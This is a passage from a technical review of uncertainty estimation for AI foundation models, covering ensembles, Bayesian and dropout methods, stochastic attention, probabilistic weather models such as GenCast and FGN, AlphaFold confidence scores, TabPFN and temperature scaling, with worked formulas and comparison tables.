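Committees of existing pretrained models need no further training, and their members may share fewer errors because different groups designed them. It is hard to know how many fewer, since developers often use the same data. *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (2026) compares AI climate models, with five runs of each, to an ensemble of conventional physics-based models, and finds that the AI models disagree less. The AI models could be closer to the truth or could share more errors, and it is impossible to tell which from the disagreement alone.

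Such a comparison also has to separate disagreement between models from the chance variation between runs of one model. If σ_M² is the true variance between models, σ_I² the variance between runs and n the number of runs per model, the measured variance between the models' averages is, on average,

σ_M² + σ_I²/n

Identical models with five runs each would therefore appear to disagree, and the variance between them would be one fifth of the variance between runs. The AI models still disagreed less after a correction for this.

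### Dropout and distributions over weights

Other methods get several predictions from one trained network. Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's units at each training step to keep the network from relying too much on any one of them. Developers normally turn it off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and runs the same input through the network several times. The mean of the results is the prediction, and their spread is the estimate of uncertainty.

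Its inventors interpreted this as approximate Bayesian inference. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues were sceptical, arguing that a Bayesian estimate has to depend on the training data, whereas the developer often fixes the dropout rate in advance. They found it more plausible to regard the method as an ensemble whose members share most of their weights.

Bayesian methods proper start from a probability distribution over the weights. If θ stands for the weights and D for the data, Bayes' rule gives

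p(θ | D) ∝ p(D | θ) p(θ)

The prior p(θ) describes which weights θ were plausible before training, and the posterior p(θ | D) describes which remain plausible after training on the data D. A prediction averages over the posterior. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a large network, so practical methods approximate it, usually with a normal distribution around the trained weights, and draw T sets of weights from the approximation.

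Even the normal approximation can be too large to store, because its covariance matrix has d² entries for a model with d weights. Ryu (2026), in *Bayesian DL & UQ Part 7*, puts the storage at 1.3 petabytes for an image model with 25.6 million weights. The same calculation gives more than 300,000 exabytes for a language model with 405 billion weights.

Researchers therefore limit the distribution to a small part of the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a pretrained weight matrix W₀ and learns only a correction made of two thin matrices:

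W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million entries, while B and A of rank 8 have 65,536 between them. There are several ways to put a distribution over an adapter of this kind:

- SWAG saves the weights at intervals during training and fits a normal distribution to the saved copies. MultiSWAG repeats this for several independent trainings and mixes the results.
- Variational optimizers such as IVON learn a mean and a variance for every weight during training itself.
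- A Laplace approximation starts from the finished adapter and measures how sharply the training loss rises when the weights move. The distribution is wide in directions where the loss stays flat, because the data say little about them.

The costs differ mainly in whether they fall before or during use:

| Method | Extra training | Cost of one prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble of M models | M − 1 further full trainings | M runs |
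| Shared backbone | The new heads only | One backbone run plus all heads |
| Committee of existing models | None | One run of each model |
| Monte Carlo dropout | None, if the model was trained with dropout | T runs |
| SWAG | Saving weights over a longer training run | T runs |
| MultiSWAG | The same for each independent training | T runs |
| Variational optimizer | A training run with about twice the memory per trained weight | T runs |
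| Laplace approximation | One measurement of the loss around the finished weights | Usually T runs |

### Stochastic attention

Yadav and colleagues propose a method that changes no weights at all. It applies to transformers, the design behind most foundation models, which divide an input into pieces called tokens, such as patches of a weather map. In an attention layer, each token gathers information from the others. The network computes weights π_j that add up to one and outputs a weighted average of the tokens' value vectors v_j:

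o = Σ π_j v_j

Numbers that add up to one can serve as probabilities. Stochastic attention draws ν tokens at random with these probabilities and outputs the plain average of their value vectors. The expected result is still o, and its covariance is

Cov = (1/ν) Σ π_j (v_j − o)(v_j − o)ᵀ

For example, if two tokens have values 0 and 10 and each has weight ½, the ordinary output is 5, and the average of nine draws has a standard deviation of about 1.7. If the weights are 0.99 and 0.01, the standard deviation falls to about 0.3. The randomness is therefore larger when the network divides its attention between tokens with different values than when it concentrates on one. The network's existing weights determine this pattern, and ν sets only the overall size of the randomness. The mathematics does not guarantee that divided attention goes with larger forecast errors, so that has to be tested.

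To choose ν, Yadav and colleagues compare two distances on held-out cases. One is the distance from the ordinary forecast f(x) to a single randomized forecast f_ν(x), and the other is the distance from the ordinary forecast to the true outcome y:

R_ν = ‖f_ν(x) − f(x)‖,  Z = ‖y − f(x)‖

They pick the ν that minimizes the average of (R_ν − Z)². For ClimaX, the weather model, the search took three minutes on one GPU and gave ν = 9. Fitting a separate ν for each layer, or for each of the 128 attention heads, took 33 to 44 minutes and hardly changed the calibration.

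Eight tests on TimesFM, the time-series model, covered four datasets at two forecast lengths each. Stochastic attention had the PIT histogram closest to flat in six of the tests and the narrowest intervals in all eight, although the competing methods benefited from a rescaling step that multiplies each ensemble's spread by a constant fitted to held-out data. In the one test with reported preparation times, stochastic attention took 3 minutes and the other methods took 5 to 47.

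The ClimaX test was larger. The task was to forecast the height of a pressure surface in the middle of the atmosphere three days ahead. Yadav and colleagues repeated the procedure 20 times, or 8 times for MultiSWAG because it takes more computation. Among the competing methods, contextual dropout learns dropout rates that depend on the input, and hierarchical stochastic attention builds randomness into the attention layers during training.

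| Method | Distance from flat PIT histogram | Same, after rescaling | Interval width (m²/s²) | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG | 0.225 | 0.068 | 1,040 | 28.6 hours |
| MultiSWAG | 0.224 | 0.068 | 972 | 11.9 days |
| IVON | 0.238 | 0.106 | 1,409 | 14.1 hours |
| Contextual dropout | 0.115 | 0.069 | 932 | 34.7 hours |
| Hierarchical stochastic attention | 0.186 | 0.041 | 2,453 | 33.0 hours |
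| Stochastic attention | 0.047 | not rescaled | 672 | 3 minutes |

The widths for the competing methods are those of their rescaled versions, and comparing them somewhat overstates stochastic attention's advantage. Its nominal 90% intervals contained 80% of outcomes, while the rescaled competitors' contained 92–93%. If errors were normally distributed, its intervals would have to be about 1.4 times as wide to raise coverage from 80% to 92.5%. Their width would then be roughly 930, the same as contextual dropout's. Its advantage in preparation time is much harder to attribute to the difference in coverage.

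One randomized run takes at most 11% longer than an ordinary one at the values of ν that the search selected. But the test used 19 runs per forecast, so producing the distribution takes about twenty times as much computation as a single forecast. Averaging the 19 runs also lowers accuracy slightly. The correlation between forecast and actual departures from normal was 0.957, compared with 0.968 for the ordinary forecast, which can still be run.

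The eight regression tasks, which included predicting the strength of concrete and the quality of wine, used small transformers trained from scratch. Stochastic attention was the best calibrated method on six. On the protein dataset Monte Carlo dropout was significantly better, and on a dataset about ship engines hierarchical stochastic attention had intervals less than half as wide. A more general weakness was that calibration depended on the accuracy of the underlying model. The 90% intervals contained 87–89% of outcomes on the three tasks with the most accurate models, but 52% on the protein task and 36% on the wine task. On the wine task the search had already chosen the most random setting, ν = 1, so the method could not widen its intervals further. Fixed-width intervals taken directly from held-out errors scored better than stochastic attention on five of the eight tasks.

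Yadav and colleagues also tested conditions missing from the tuning data. When they left winter out of the ClimaX calibration year, ν rose from 9 to 12, which made the winter intervals narrower and their calibration worse. The rescaling constants of the other methods changed by at most 1.4%. In the regression tasks, they held out the highest values of one input at a time, which forces the model to extrapolate. Average coverage fell to 49%, with a value of 12% on one dataset, while the rescaled single-model methods averaged 69–81%.

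MultiSWAG was run on only 24 of the 183 extrapolation tests because it needs ten training runs per test. On those 24, it had the best average calibration, mainly because it kept 91% coverage on the ship-engine data, where every other method fell well short. Yadav and colleagues conclude that independent training runs provide information about model uncertainty that no single-model method reproduced there. They suggest combining the two approaches.

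### A comparison on an image model

In *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation*, Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich (2026) tested four methods on SAM2, a pretrained image model. The task was to label every pixel of a street photograph as road, car, person and so on. They added a decoder to the pretrained encoder and trained the combined model on clear-weather photographs, then tested it on clear images and on images with simulated rain or fog.

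One method was Monte Carlo dropout with ten runs, and another was an ensemble of ten decoders on one shared encoder. Test-time augmentation runs the model on flipped and resized copies of the image and compares the answers. Evidential learning, the only one that doesn't use disagreement, trains the network to output its own uncertainty.

| Method | Accuracy, clear (%) | ECE, clear (%) | ECE, rain (%) | ECE, fog (%) | Wrong pixels flagged, clear (%) | Time per image (ms) |
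|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 76.6 | 0.95 | 5.09 | 3.09 | 76 | 59 |
| Test-time augmentation | 76.8 | 1.76 | 0.84 | 7.46 | 81 | 203 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 76.1 | 1.30 | 5.33 | 5.67 | 80 | 656 |
| Shared-encoder ensemble | 74.4 | 0.65 | 7.07 | 4.82 | 92 | 315 |
| Evidential learning | 70.8 | 4.97 | 12.24 | 14.26 | 51 | 73 |

Accuracy here is the average overlap between predicted and true regions. A pixel is flagged if its uncertainty is above the median for its image. Since this flags half of all pixels, random scores would flag about 50% of the wrong ones. Evidential learning did hardly better.

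On clear images, the shared-encoder ensemble was the best calibrated and flagged the most errors, but it lost about two points of accuracy and took five times as long to run. Its large decoders require much more computation than the one-layer heads used in chemistry. In rain and fog, its calibration error was higher than the plain model's, although it still flagged 89% of the wrong pixels in fog. Test-time augmentation had by far the lowest calibration error in rain but the second highest in fog. A developer could not have predicted how a method would perform in fog from its results on clear or rainy images.

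The order changed again on a small set of indoor photographs. The plain model was the worst calibrated there, with an ECE of 16.8%, and test-time augmentation was the best, with 3.0%. Monte Carlo dropout was the slowest method everywhere and often did worse than the plain model. Landgraf and colleagues did not include an ensemble of fully independent models, so their results don't show how much uncertainty information is lost by sharing the encoder. They also report only one number for each setting, so the smaller differences are hard to interpret.

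### Do large models need Bayesian methods?

Papamarkou and colleagues made the case for Bayesian methods in a 2024 position paper, *Bayesian Deep Learning is Needed in the Age of Large-Scale AI*. In Ryu's summary, uncertainty estimates become more necessary as models grow and people base more consequential decisions on them. Ryu concedes that the traditional methods do not work directly at this scale, but argues that adapters have changed the problem, because a careful approximation over a few important weights can be more useful than a crude one over all of them. Ryu also points to recent samplers that correct a bias in earlier ones and might eventually allow nearly exact sampling for an adapter or a last layer.

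Part of this argument supports uncertainty estimates of any kind. The specifically Bayesian claim is that they should come from a posterior, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had already questioned in 2016. In their view, the quality of a Bayesian estimate depends on how good the approximation is and whether the prior is correct, and people often choose priors for convenience. Averaging over a posterior also assumes that one of the candidate models is true. If none is, a plain combination of models can do better. Even exact Bayesian averaging does not guarantee good behaviour when the data change. Jiménez and colleagues criticise both Bayesian methods and ensembles because neither can include the bias that all the plausible models share.

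The results on ClimaX support the sceptics on computing time and calibration. SWAG and IVON took between half a day and just over a day to prepare, and their intervals were far too narrow until Yadav and colleagues rescaled them using held-out data. Poor tuning does not seem to be the reason, because enlarging SWAG's variance by a factor of 64 made its 95% intervals eight times as wide but raised their coverage on validation data from 9% to only 60%.

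A Bayesian could fairly object to this test. A distribution over weights represents only epistemic uncertainty, but Yadav and colleagues compared its samples with real outcomes without adding a noise term, so the intervals were bound to be too narrow whenever outcomes were partly random. Tuning ν, by contrast, fits the spread to the total error. The distributions also covered only the adapters, so they left out uncertainty about the frozen weights, which are the great majority of the model's weights.

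The objection explains the narrow intervals, but it also means that a posterior over an adapter is an incomplete uncertainty estimate. Someone still has to supply the noise term and check the total against held-out cases, as they would for a non-Bayesian ensemble. The best evidence that uncertainty about the weights matters is MultiSWAG's success at extrapolation, which Yadav and colleagues attribute to its independent training runs, a feature it shares with deep ensembles. Showing that the Bayesian approach is better would require a posterior that outperforms an ensemble with the same noise term and computing budget on data unlike the training data.

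## Models trained to predict a distribution or their own error

The spread of an ordinary ensemble can easily be too narrow or too wide, because its members aren't trained to differ by the right amount. Developers can instead train a network to output its uncertainty, using a loss that penalizes uncertainty estimates that don't fit the outcomes.

### Three training losses

The simplest choice is to have the network predict a mean μ and a variance σ² and train it with the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, as Lakshminarayanan and colleagues did for the networks in their deep ensembles. Suppose the predicted mean is off by 2°C. Apart from a constant, the loss is 2.0 if the network predicted a standard deviation of 1°C, 1.2 if it predicted 2°C, and 1.5 if it predicted 4°C. Over many similar cases, the σ² that minimizes the loss is the average squared error.

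One drawback appears in the gradient, which determines how strongly an error corrects the mean during training:

∂loss/∂μ = (μ − y) / σ²

When the predicted standard deviation is 4°C, the same error corrects the predicted mean only a sixteenth as strongly in training as when it is 1°C. The network can therefore end up predicting a large variance on hard cases instead of learning to predict them accurately. The normal distribution also has only one peak, so for the storm that will pass either north or south of an island, even the best-fitting normal distribution makes a direct hit the most likely outcome.

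Quantile loss, also called pinball loss, assumes no particular shape. The network outputs a value q that the outcome should stay below with probability τ, and the loss is

τ(y − q) if y ≥ q

(1 − τ)(q − y) if y < q

Suppose a network predicts 30°C as the 90th percentile of tomorrow's maximum temperature. If the maximum is 32°C, the loss is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. If it is 28°C, the loss is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. Raising the prediction slightly reduces the loss by 0.9 per degree on days hotter than predicted and increases it by 0.1 per degree on cooler days. These effects balance when nine times as many days fall below the prediction as above it, which makes it the 90th percentile. A network that predicts the 5th and 95th percentiles gives a 90% interval, and some interatomic potentials have outputs of this kind. However, the network gives only the percentiles it was trained for, and its predicted 95th percentile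 can be lower than its predicted 90th unless the design prevents this.

The CRPS is twice the average of the quantile loss over all values of τ, so training on it amounts to training every percentile at once. It also suits networks that produce random samples instead of a formula for the distribution. With two samples x₁ and x₂, the fair version is

loss = ½|x₁ − y| + ½|x₂ − y| − ½|x₁ − x₂|

This is zero if the outcome lies between the two samples, and otherwise it is the distance from the outcome to the nearer one. The network can't keep it low just by making the samples very different, because it draws both from the same distribution. They therefore land on the same side of the outcome at least half the time, and if the distribution is too wide, even the nearer one is then often far off.

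### GenCast: from noise to a forecast

A global weather forecast has too many numbers for anyone to write down their joint distribution. Google DeepMind's GenCast describes the weather with 84 variables on a grid of 720 by 1,440 points, or about 87 million numbers. Like many image generators, it is a diffusion model, which produces samples by gradually removing noise.

Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning*, describe how they trained it on 40 years of the ERA5 reconstruction. They took the change in the weather over 12 hours, added random noise to it, and trained a network to recover the original change from the noisy version and the two preceding weather states. The loss was squared error. To make a forecast, GenCast then works as follows:

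1. It starts from a field of pure random noise covering the globe.
2. The network estimates the clean field, given the noisy one and the two latest weather states.
3. A numerical solver moves the noisy field part of the way towards that estimate. It takes 20 such steps at falling noise levels, which require 39 runs of the network.
4. The result is added to the current weather, which gives the state 12 hours later.
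5. The process repeats with new noise, 30 times for a 15-day forecast.

Squared error normally produces averages, so it is not obvious why this gives realistic weather. A one-number version of the storm shows the reason. Let x be +1 if the storm passes to the north and −1 if it passes to the south, with equal chances, and let z be x plus normal noise of standard deviation σ. The estimate of x with the lowest squared error is

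E[x | z] = tanh(z / σ²)

With heavy noise, say σ = 3 and z = 1, the estimate is 0.11, close to the average of the two tracks. Later, with σ = 0.5 and z = 0.5, it is 0.96, so the storm is almost certainly going north. The first small steps hardly favour either track, but each step makes the next estimate more definite. Different starting noise leads to different tracks, and few forecasts end up between the two.

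Price and colleagues tested what the diffusion process adds by training a similar network to make a single forecast, then running it from slightly altered weather states to produce an ensemble. This ensemble was consistently overconfident. Its spread-skill ratio was well below 1, and histograms of where the outcome ranked among its members were U-shaped. Its CRPS was nevertheless as good as or better than that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 82% of the combinations of variable, height and lead time, which again shows that a forecast can have a good CRPS and poor calibration. GenCast's spread-skill ratio was typically just below 1, and its histograms tended to be flat. Its CRPS was significantly better than that of ECMWF's ensemble on 97.2% of the 1,320 combinations.

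They also checked whether the maps were realistic as a whole. The total output of a group of wind farms varies more if the wind rises and falls at all of them together, so a good forecast of the total must capture how the winds at different farms are related. In a simplified test with the locations of 5,344 real wind farms, GenCast's CRPS for regional wind power was about 20% better than that of ECMWF's ensemble for forecasts up to two days ahead.

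### FGN: random weights and a loss at single locations

FGN, or functional generative network, is the model that Alet and colleagues built at Google DeepMind to improve on GenCast. It has no noisy field to clean up. Before each six-hour step, it draws 32 random numbers and uses them to alter the network's own calculations, then produces the next weather state in a single run. If ε stands for the 32 numbers, θ* for the trained weights and Δ for a learned matrix that turns the random numbers into changes in the weights, the weights for that step are

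θ = θ* + Δε

The random numbers control the scale and offset in the network's normalization layers, which keep its internal values in a suitable range. Training makes two forecasts from the same weather with different random numbers, computes at every location the two-sample loss given earlier, and averages it over locations, variables and heights. Later stages of training run the model for up to eight steps in a row, so it also learns from errors that build up.

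Alet and colleagues trained four networks separately from scratch. In their tests, each network generated 14 of the 56 ensemble members, running each member from start to finish. A 15-day forecast takes just under a minute on one chip, about an eighth of the time GenCast takes, although FGN is a larger model and produces twice as many time steps.

The loss does not require the maps to be coherent. As in the example of heatwaves in two cities, a model can give the right probability of a heatwave in each city but the wrong probability of heatwaves in both at once. In principle, a separate model for every location could minimize the loss and produce maps that look like static.

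FGN's design makes such maps hard to produce. The same 32 random numbers affect every location through shared weights, so for a given starting state, the 87 million outputs can vary in only 32 independent ways. Alet and colleagues speculate that under this constraint, the easiest way to get the right spread everywhere is to learn how places vary together.

Their tests support the result but not necessarily the explanation. FGN's CRPS was 8.7% better than GenCast's on average when they averaged the forecasts over regions 120 to 3,828 km across, and 7.5% better when they took the highest value in each region. GenCast's training covers the whole map at once, so one might have expected it to do better on this test. The constraint may be slightly too tight. Some humidity forecasts contain faint honeycomb patterns that follow the network's internal mesh, and Alet and colleagues suggest that a few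 more random numbers might remove them.

At single locations, FGN had a better CRPS than GenCast on 99.9% of the combinations tested, by 6.5% on average and by up to 18%. Only part of this advantage comes from the new method. A single-network version with GenCast's size and 12-hour steps, and no training on several steps in a row, was better by 2.7%. Adding that training raised the advantage to 4%. The rest came from larger networks, shorter steps and an ensemble of four networks, but the CRPS comparison doesn't separate the ensemble's contribution from the other two.

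Separate training runs also risk producing a faulty network. One network produced unstable forecasts during validation, and Alet and colleagues had to replace it with one trained from a different random start.

### Does the spread match the error?

In these tests, FGN's spread-skill ratio stayed close to 1 at all lead times, while GenCast's was slightly worse for the first five to seven days. The GenCast version tested had been adapted to live data and is a little less well calibrated than the original.

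*Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting* (2026) reports a similar result for regional models, comparing HRRRCast, which uses diffusion, with a separate model trained on the CRPS. The diffusion ensemble was systematically too narrow, while the CRPS-trained ensemble was closer to the ideal ratio for most variables. Both ensembles were too narrow for rainfall and radar reflectivity, which matter most for severe storms.

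Training on a proper score does not guarantee the right spread, however. *Vernier* (2026), which covers surface weather at scales below a kilometre, tried several variants of its training loss and found that those with a lower fair CRPS tended to have a lower spread-skill ratio. If its 64-member ensemble were calibrated, the observed wind would exceed every member in about 1.5% of hours, but it did so in 2.6%. *U-Cast* (2026) also reports overconfidence for pressure and surface wind at short to medium range. *Xaurora*, the generative version of Aurora, had its narrowest ensembles relative to the error at short lead times, and widening them in post-processing improved the CRPS for temperature by up to 15%.

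A model may not need to learn a distribution, since a statistical correction could add one later. Nath, Sow and colleagues (2026) tested this on rainfall in Africa in *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts*. They applied the same correction, based on past forecasts and observed rainfall, to FGN, GenCast, ECMWF's ensemble, and GraphCast, an AI model that gives only one forecast. After correction, GraphCast was about as good as FGN overall over the years both covered, but FGN was significantly better at longer lead times.

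A single forecast with a good correction may be enough for rain at one place in the next few days. But the correction gives a separate distribution for each place. A river basin manager also needs to know how likely heavy rain is in several valleys at once, and the separate distributions alone do not provide that probability.

### Confidence scores for protein structures

Protein structure models usually predict a score for their own accuracy instead. AlphaFold, also from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. It gives each amino acid, or residue, a score from 0 to 100 called pLDDT. Users commonly treat values above 90 as very high confidence and values below 50 as very low.

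The score estimates the local distance difference test (lDDT), which compares a predicted structure with an experimental one. *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions* explains that the lDDT is calculated from pairs of atoms that are close together in the experimental structure. It is the average of four shares, which are the percentages of these pairs whose predicted distance is correct to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å. For example, shares of 50%, 70%, 90% and 98% give an lDDT of 77. The experimental structure is known during training, so the developers can calculate the real lDDT and train a small additional network, the confidence head, to predict it from the main network's internal representation of each residue.

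A pLDDT of 90 therefore means that the expected lDDT is about 90, not that the structure has a 90% chance of being right. *Fold or flop* also points out that pLDDT covers only the local shape. If a protein consists of two rigid parts joined by a flexible link, AlphaFold can get both parts right but place them wrongly relative to each other.

The predicted aligned error (PAE) covers that case. For each pair of residues i and j, it estimates how far j would be from its true position if the predicted and true structures were aligned at i. In the example, the PAE should be low for two residues in the same part and high for residues in different parts. It is trained similarly to pLDDT, with the actual errors as targets.

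AlphaFold 3 is harder to train to predict its own error because it generates structures by diffusion. Each training step removes noise only once, so there is no finished structure to grade. Abramson, Adler and colleagues solved this by running a shortened version of the generation process during training and comparing the result with the known structure (*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, 2024). They also note that a diffusion model gives sharply defined local structure even where it is uncertain about the positions, and can produce plausible but false structure in regions that have no fixed shape. To reduce such false structure, they added training data predicted by an older AlphaFold version, which shows these regions as long loose loops. A user can't judge AlphaFold 3's reliability from how tidy the structure looks, which makes the confidence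 scores more important.

### How far the protein scores can be trusted

pLDDT works well on ordinary proteins. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* compared it with the real lDDT for 10,215 recently published protein chains and found it well calibrated. *SimpleFold* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.77 between pLDDT and real lDDT for SimpleFold, a more recent model with a separately trained pLDDT module.

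The scores are less reliable for protein complexes, where researchers want to know whether two proteins bind in the predicted way. The usual measure is ipTM, which summarizes the PAE between chains:

ipTM = max over i of the average over j of 1 / (1 + (PAE_ij / d₀)²)

Here j runs over the residues in other chains, and d₀ is a distance that depends on the length of those chains. A pair contributes 1 if its predicted error is zero and ½ if the error equals d₀. People often read the result as a probability because it lies between 0 and 1, but it was not fitted as one.

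Sagadinov, Viliuga and Elofsson (2026), in *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality*, graded predicted complexes with DockQ, a standard measure of how well the contact between two proteins matches the experiment. They counted how often the predictions reached each of three quality levels, then fitted a rising curve for each level that converts ipTM into a probability of success. The first three columns of numbers are for a general set of 1,922 complexes, and the last two are for a separate set of 304 complexes from the AlphaFold database.

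| Quality required | AUROC of ipTM | ECE of ipTM | ECE with fitted curve | ECE of ipTM, new set | ECE with the old curve, new set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 0.89 | 0.077 | 0.020 | 0.102 | 0.116 |
| Medium | 0.91 | 0.196 | 0.009 | 0.092 | 0.163 |
| High | 0.88 | 0.443 | 0.012 | 0.309 | 0.081 |

ipTM ranks complexes well, as its AUROC values show, but its calibration error is large because one number cannot be the probability of three different events. A researcher who selected complexes for laboratory work and read their ipTM as the chance of a high-quality structure would expect far more successes than occur. The fitted curve nearly removed the error on the general set. On the new set, it was worse than the raw score at two of the three quality levels, although about 30 complexes with known structures were enough to fit a better curve.

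High confidence can also accompany a wrong answer to the researcher's question. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) tested whether AlphaFold 3 predicts how much a mutation deforms a protein. Keeping only structures with a pLDDT of at least 90 did not help. For the mutations that deform the protein most, the correlation between predicted and actual deformation fell faster among these structures than among all of them, probably because pLDDT measures agreement with the whole local structure, most of which a mutation may leave unchanged. Using pLDDT to judge a mutation's predicted effect is an example of what Trivedi and Nord call "construct drift".

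A small bacterial protein called Rop shows how such errors arise. Two published crystal structures show that its mutant A31P, which differs by one amino acid, folds into a different overall arrangement. According to *The Curious Case of A31P, a Topology-Switching Mutant*, both AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3 predict the normal fold for the mutant, likely because dozens of known structures with nearly the same sequence have that fold. A confidence head trained on the same structures has little basis for recognizing this exception.

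AlphaFold2's confidence can also be too low. *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures* finds regions with a pLDDT below 70 that have the packing and geometry of a real protein, and concludes that at least some are mostly correct. It is hard to tell how many, because proteins that AlphaFold predicts with low confidence rarely have experimental structures to compare with. The same shortage limits every calibration study that relies on published structures, because those structures overrepresent proteins that fold stably and are easy to study.

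### Tabular foundation models

Many scientific datasets are small tables, such as 200 alloys with their compositions and measured strengths. The traditional way to get predictions with error bars from such data is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar inputs have similar outputs. A formula called the kernel defines how quickly the similarity between outputs fades as their inputs get farther apart. The prediction at a new point is a normal distribution that usually gets wider farther from the data.

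TabPFN replaces the chosen kernel with pretraining. Its developers generate a huge number of artificial tables from random rules and train a network to predict hidden entries from the rest of each table. Some of the tables imitate causal relationships, and some have missing values or outliers. A researcher then supplies a real table as context, much like examples in a language model's prompt, and the network outputs a predictive distribution for each new row without further training. If the pretraining worked perfectly, this distribution would be the exact Bayesian answer under a prior equal to the mix of artificial tables.

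Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models*, compared TabPFN 2.5 with Gaussian processes from their own software package, GP+, using default settings for both. They scored 95% intervals from L to U with the interval score:

score = (U − L) + 40 × (distance by which the outcome misses the interval)

This equals 40 times the sum of the quantile losses for the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. The table gives medians over 20 training sets, in units of the outcome's standard deviation, and lower is better for both measures. The first five problems are artificial functions with little noise, and the last two are real datasets.

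| Problem | Inputs | Training rows | Error, GP | Error, TabPFN | Interval score, GP | Interval score, TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wing Weight | 10 | 400 | 0.007 | 0.013 | 0.033 | 0.082 |
| Griewank | 10 | 400 | 0.007 | 0.100 | 0.033 | 0.469 |
| Ackley | 10 | 400 | 0.213 | 0.210 | 1.073 | 0.993 |
| Rosenbrock | 10 | 400 | 0.337 | 0.105 | 1.588 | 0.500 |
| Buckling | 4 | 40 | 0.174 | 0.419 | 1.567 | 0.656 |
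| Elevators | 18 | 720 | 0.324 | 0.288 | 1.685 | 1.327 |
| Pumadyn | 32 | 1,280 | 0.186 | 0.250 | 0.950 | 1.137 |

Neither TabPFN nor the Gaussian process was consistently better, and on most problems the one with more accurate predictions also had the better interval score. The exception was buckling, where the Gaussian process had less than half of TabPFN's error but a worse interval score. Its intervals were so narrow that penalties for misses made up 97% of its score. TabPFN's intervals were about 15 times as wide and hardly ever missed.

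The same breakdown gives a rough check of calibration. For correct 95% intervals around a normally distributed outcome, misses contribute about 16% of the score. TabPFN's misses contributed 7% or less on four of the five artificial problems, which suggests that its intervals there were too wide. On the real datasets they contributed 20–22%, which is close to the expected share.

The Gaussian process did poorly on Rosenbrock because of its default kernel. Johnson and colleagues found that a more flexible kernel improved the result significantly, whereas changing TabPFN's settings made no meaningful difference. TabPFN's main advantage is convenience. On the largest Griewank problem, with 40 inputs and 1,600 rows, the Gaussian process took almost 14 minutes on an ordinary processor, while TabPFN took about 2 minutes on the same processor and 5 seconds on a graphics card. A carefully chosen Gaussian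 process is still the better option when the dataset is small and there is some knowledge of how the outcome should behave.

### The predicted error is also a prediction

All these error estimates, like the noise variance in a deep ensemble, come from training cases with known answers. On an input unlike those cases, the error estimate is therefore an extrapolation, like the prediction.

The estimate can be too small even on familiar inputs, because a large network often fits its training data more closely than it predicts new data. Suppose its typical error is 0.5°C in training but 1°C in use. Under the Gaussian likelihood, it learns a standard deviation of 0.5°C, and its 95% intervals then contain only about 67% of new outcomes. Large weather models can also overfit, and Alet and colleagues halved the weight of one group of variables in FGN's loss to limit overfitting as they made the networks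 bigger.

The network also learns errors relative to its training targets, so its estimate leaves out any error in the targets themselves. GenCast starts from ECMWF's best estimate of the current weather and treats it as exact. Price and colleagues note that scoring forecasts against such estimates doesn't reward a model for representing uncertainty about the starting state. Leaving out this error matters most where observations are sparse. For instance, Nath and colleagues point out that ERA5 has known biases in African rainfall.

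TabPFN is trained on artificial tables, so there is no particular reason to expect its intervals to be right when a real dataset follows a kind of rule those tables rarely contain. A Gaussian process can be wrong for the same reason, but its user can inspect and change the fitted kernel and noise level. TabPFN doesn't divide its uncertainty into noise and lack of knowledge, which makes its errors harder to diagnose.

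A model can become more overconfident when the source of its inputs changes. *High-Resolution Climate Projections Using Diffusion-Based Downscaling of a Lightweight Climate Emulator* (2026) describes two diffusion models that add fine detail to coarse climate maps. Both were already overconfident with inputs from ERA5. With inputs from an AI climate model instead, the spread-skill ratio for east-west wind fell to 0.229 for both models. One model's ratio for temperature fell to 0.108, so its typical temperature error was about nine times its spread.

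## Correcting estimates with held-out data

Developers can set aside cases with known answers, called a calibration set, to measure and correct errors in a model's uncertainty estimates. Most such corrections need only the model's outputs, so they also work for models whose weights are secret. Whether a correction still works later depends on how closely the calibration set resembles the cases the model is used on.

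### Temperature scaling and EMOS

A classifier computes a score z for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides all the scores by the same number T:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

The developer chooses the T that gives the best logarithmic score on the calibration set. A T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. If two classes have scores of 3 and 0, the first has a probability of 95% at T = 1 and 82% at T = 2. The first class is still the most probable at any T, so the correction changes the model's confidence but not its answer. If a model is overconfident on images from one scanner and underconfident on images from another, no single T corrects both.

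Huang and Razavian (2026), in *Uncertainty of Vision Medical Foundation Models*, tested temperature scaling on nine datasets of retina photographs, tissue slides and chest X-rays. For each dataset, they kept five pretrained image models unchanged and trained only a final linear layer for each. Temperature scaling lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) in 39 of the 45 combinations of model and dataset. The largest drop, from 22.4% to 10.0%, was for a model pretrained on everyday photographs and applied to Covid-19 X-rays. In the other six combinations, the ECE rose by at most 1.2 percentage points. After scaling, the best model on the same Covid-19 X-rays had an ECE of 2.4%, so scaling didn't make up for a poor choice of model.

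Some of these comparisons are questionable. On one retina dataset, a model's reported AUROC for telling disease grades apart fell from 0.90 to 0.60 after scaling. Dividing all the scores by a constant should hardly change AUROC, so the two sets of figures may come from different training runs.

Weather services have a counterpart called ensemble model output statistics (EMOS). For temperature, it replaces an ensemble that has mean m and variance s² with a normal distribution:

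N(a + b·m, c + d·s²)

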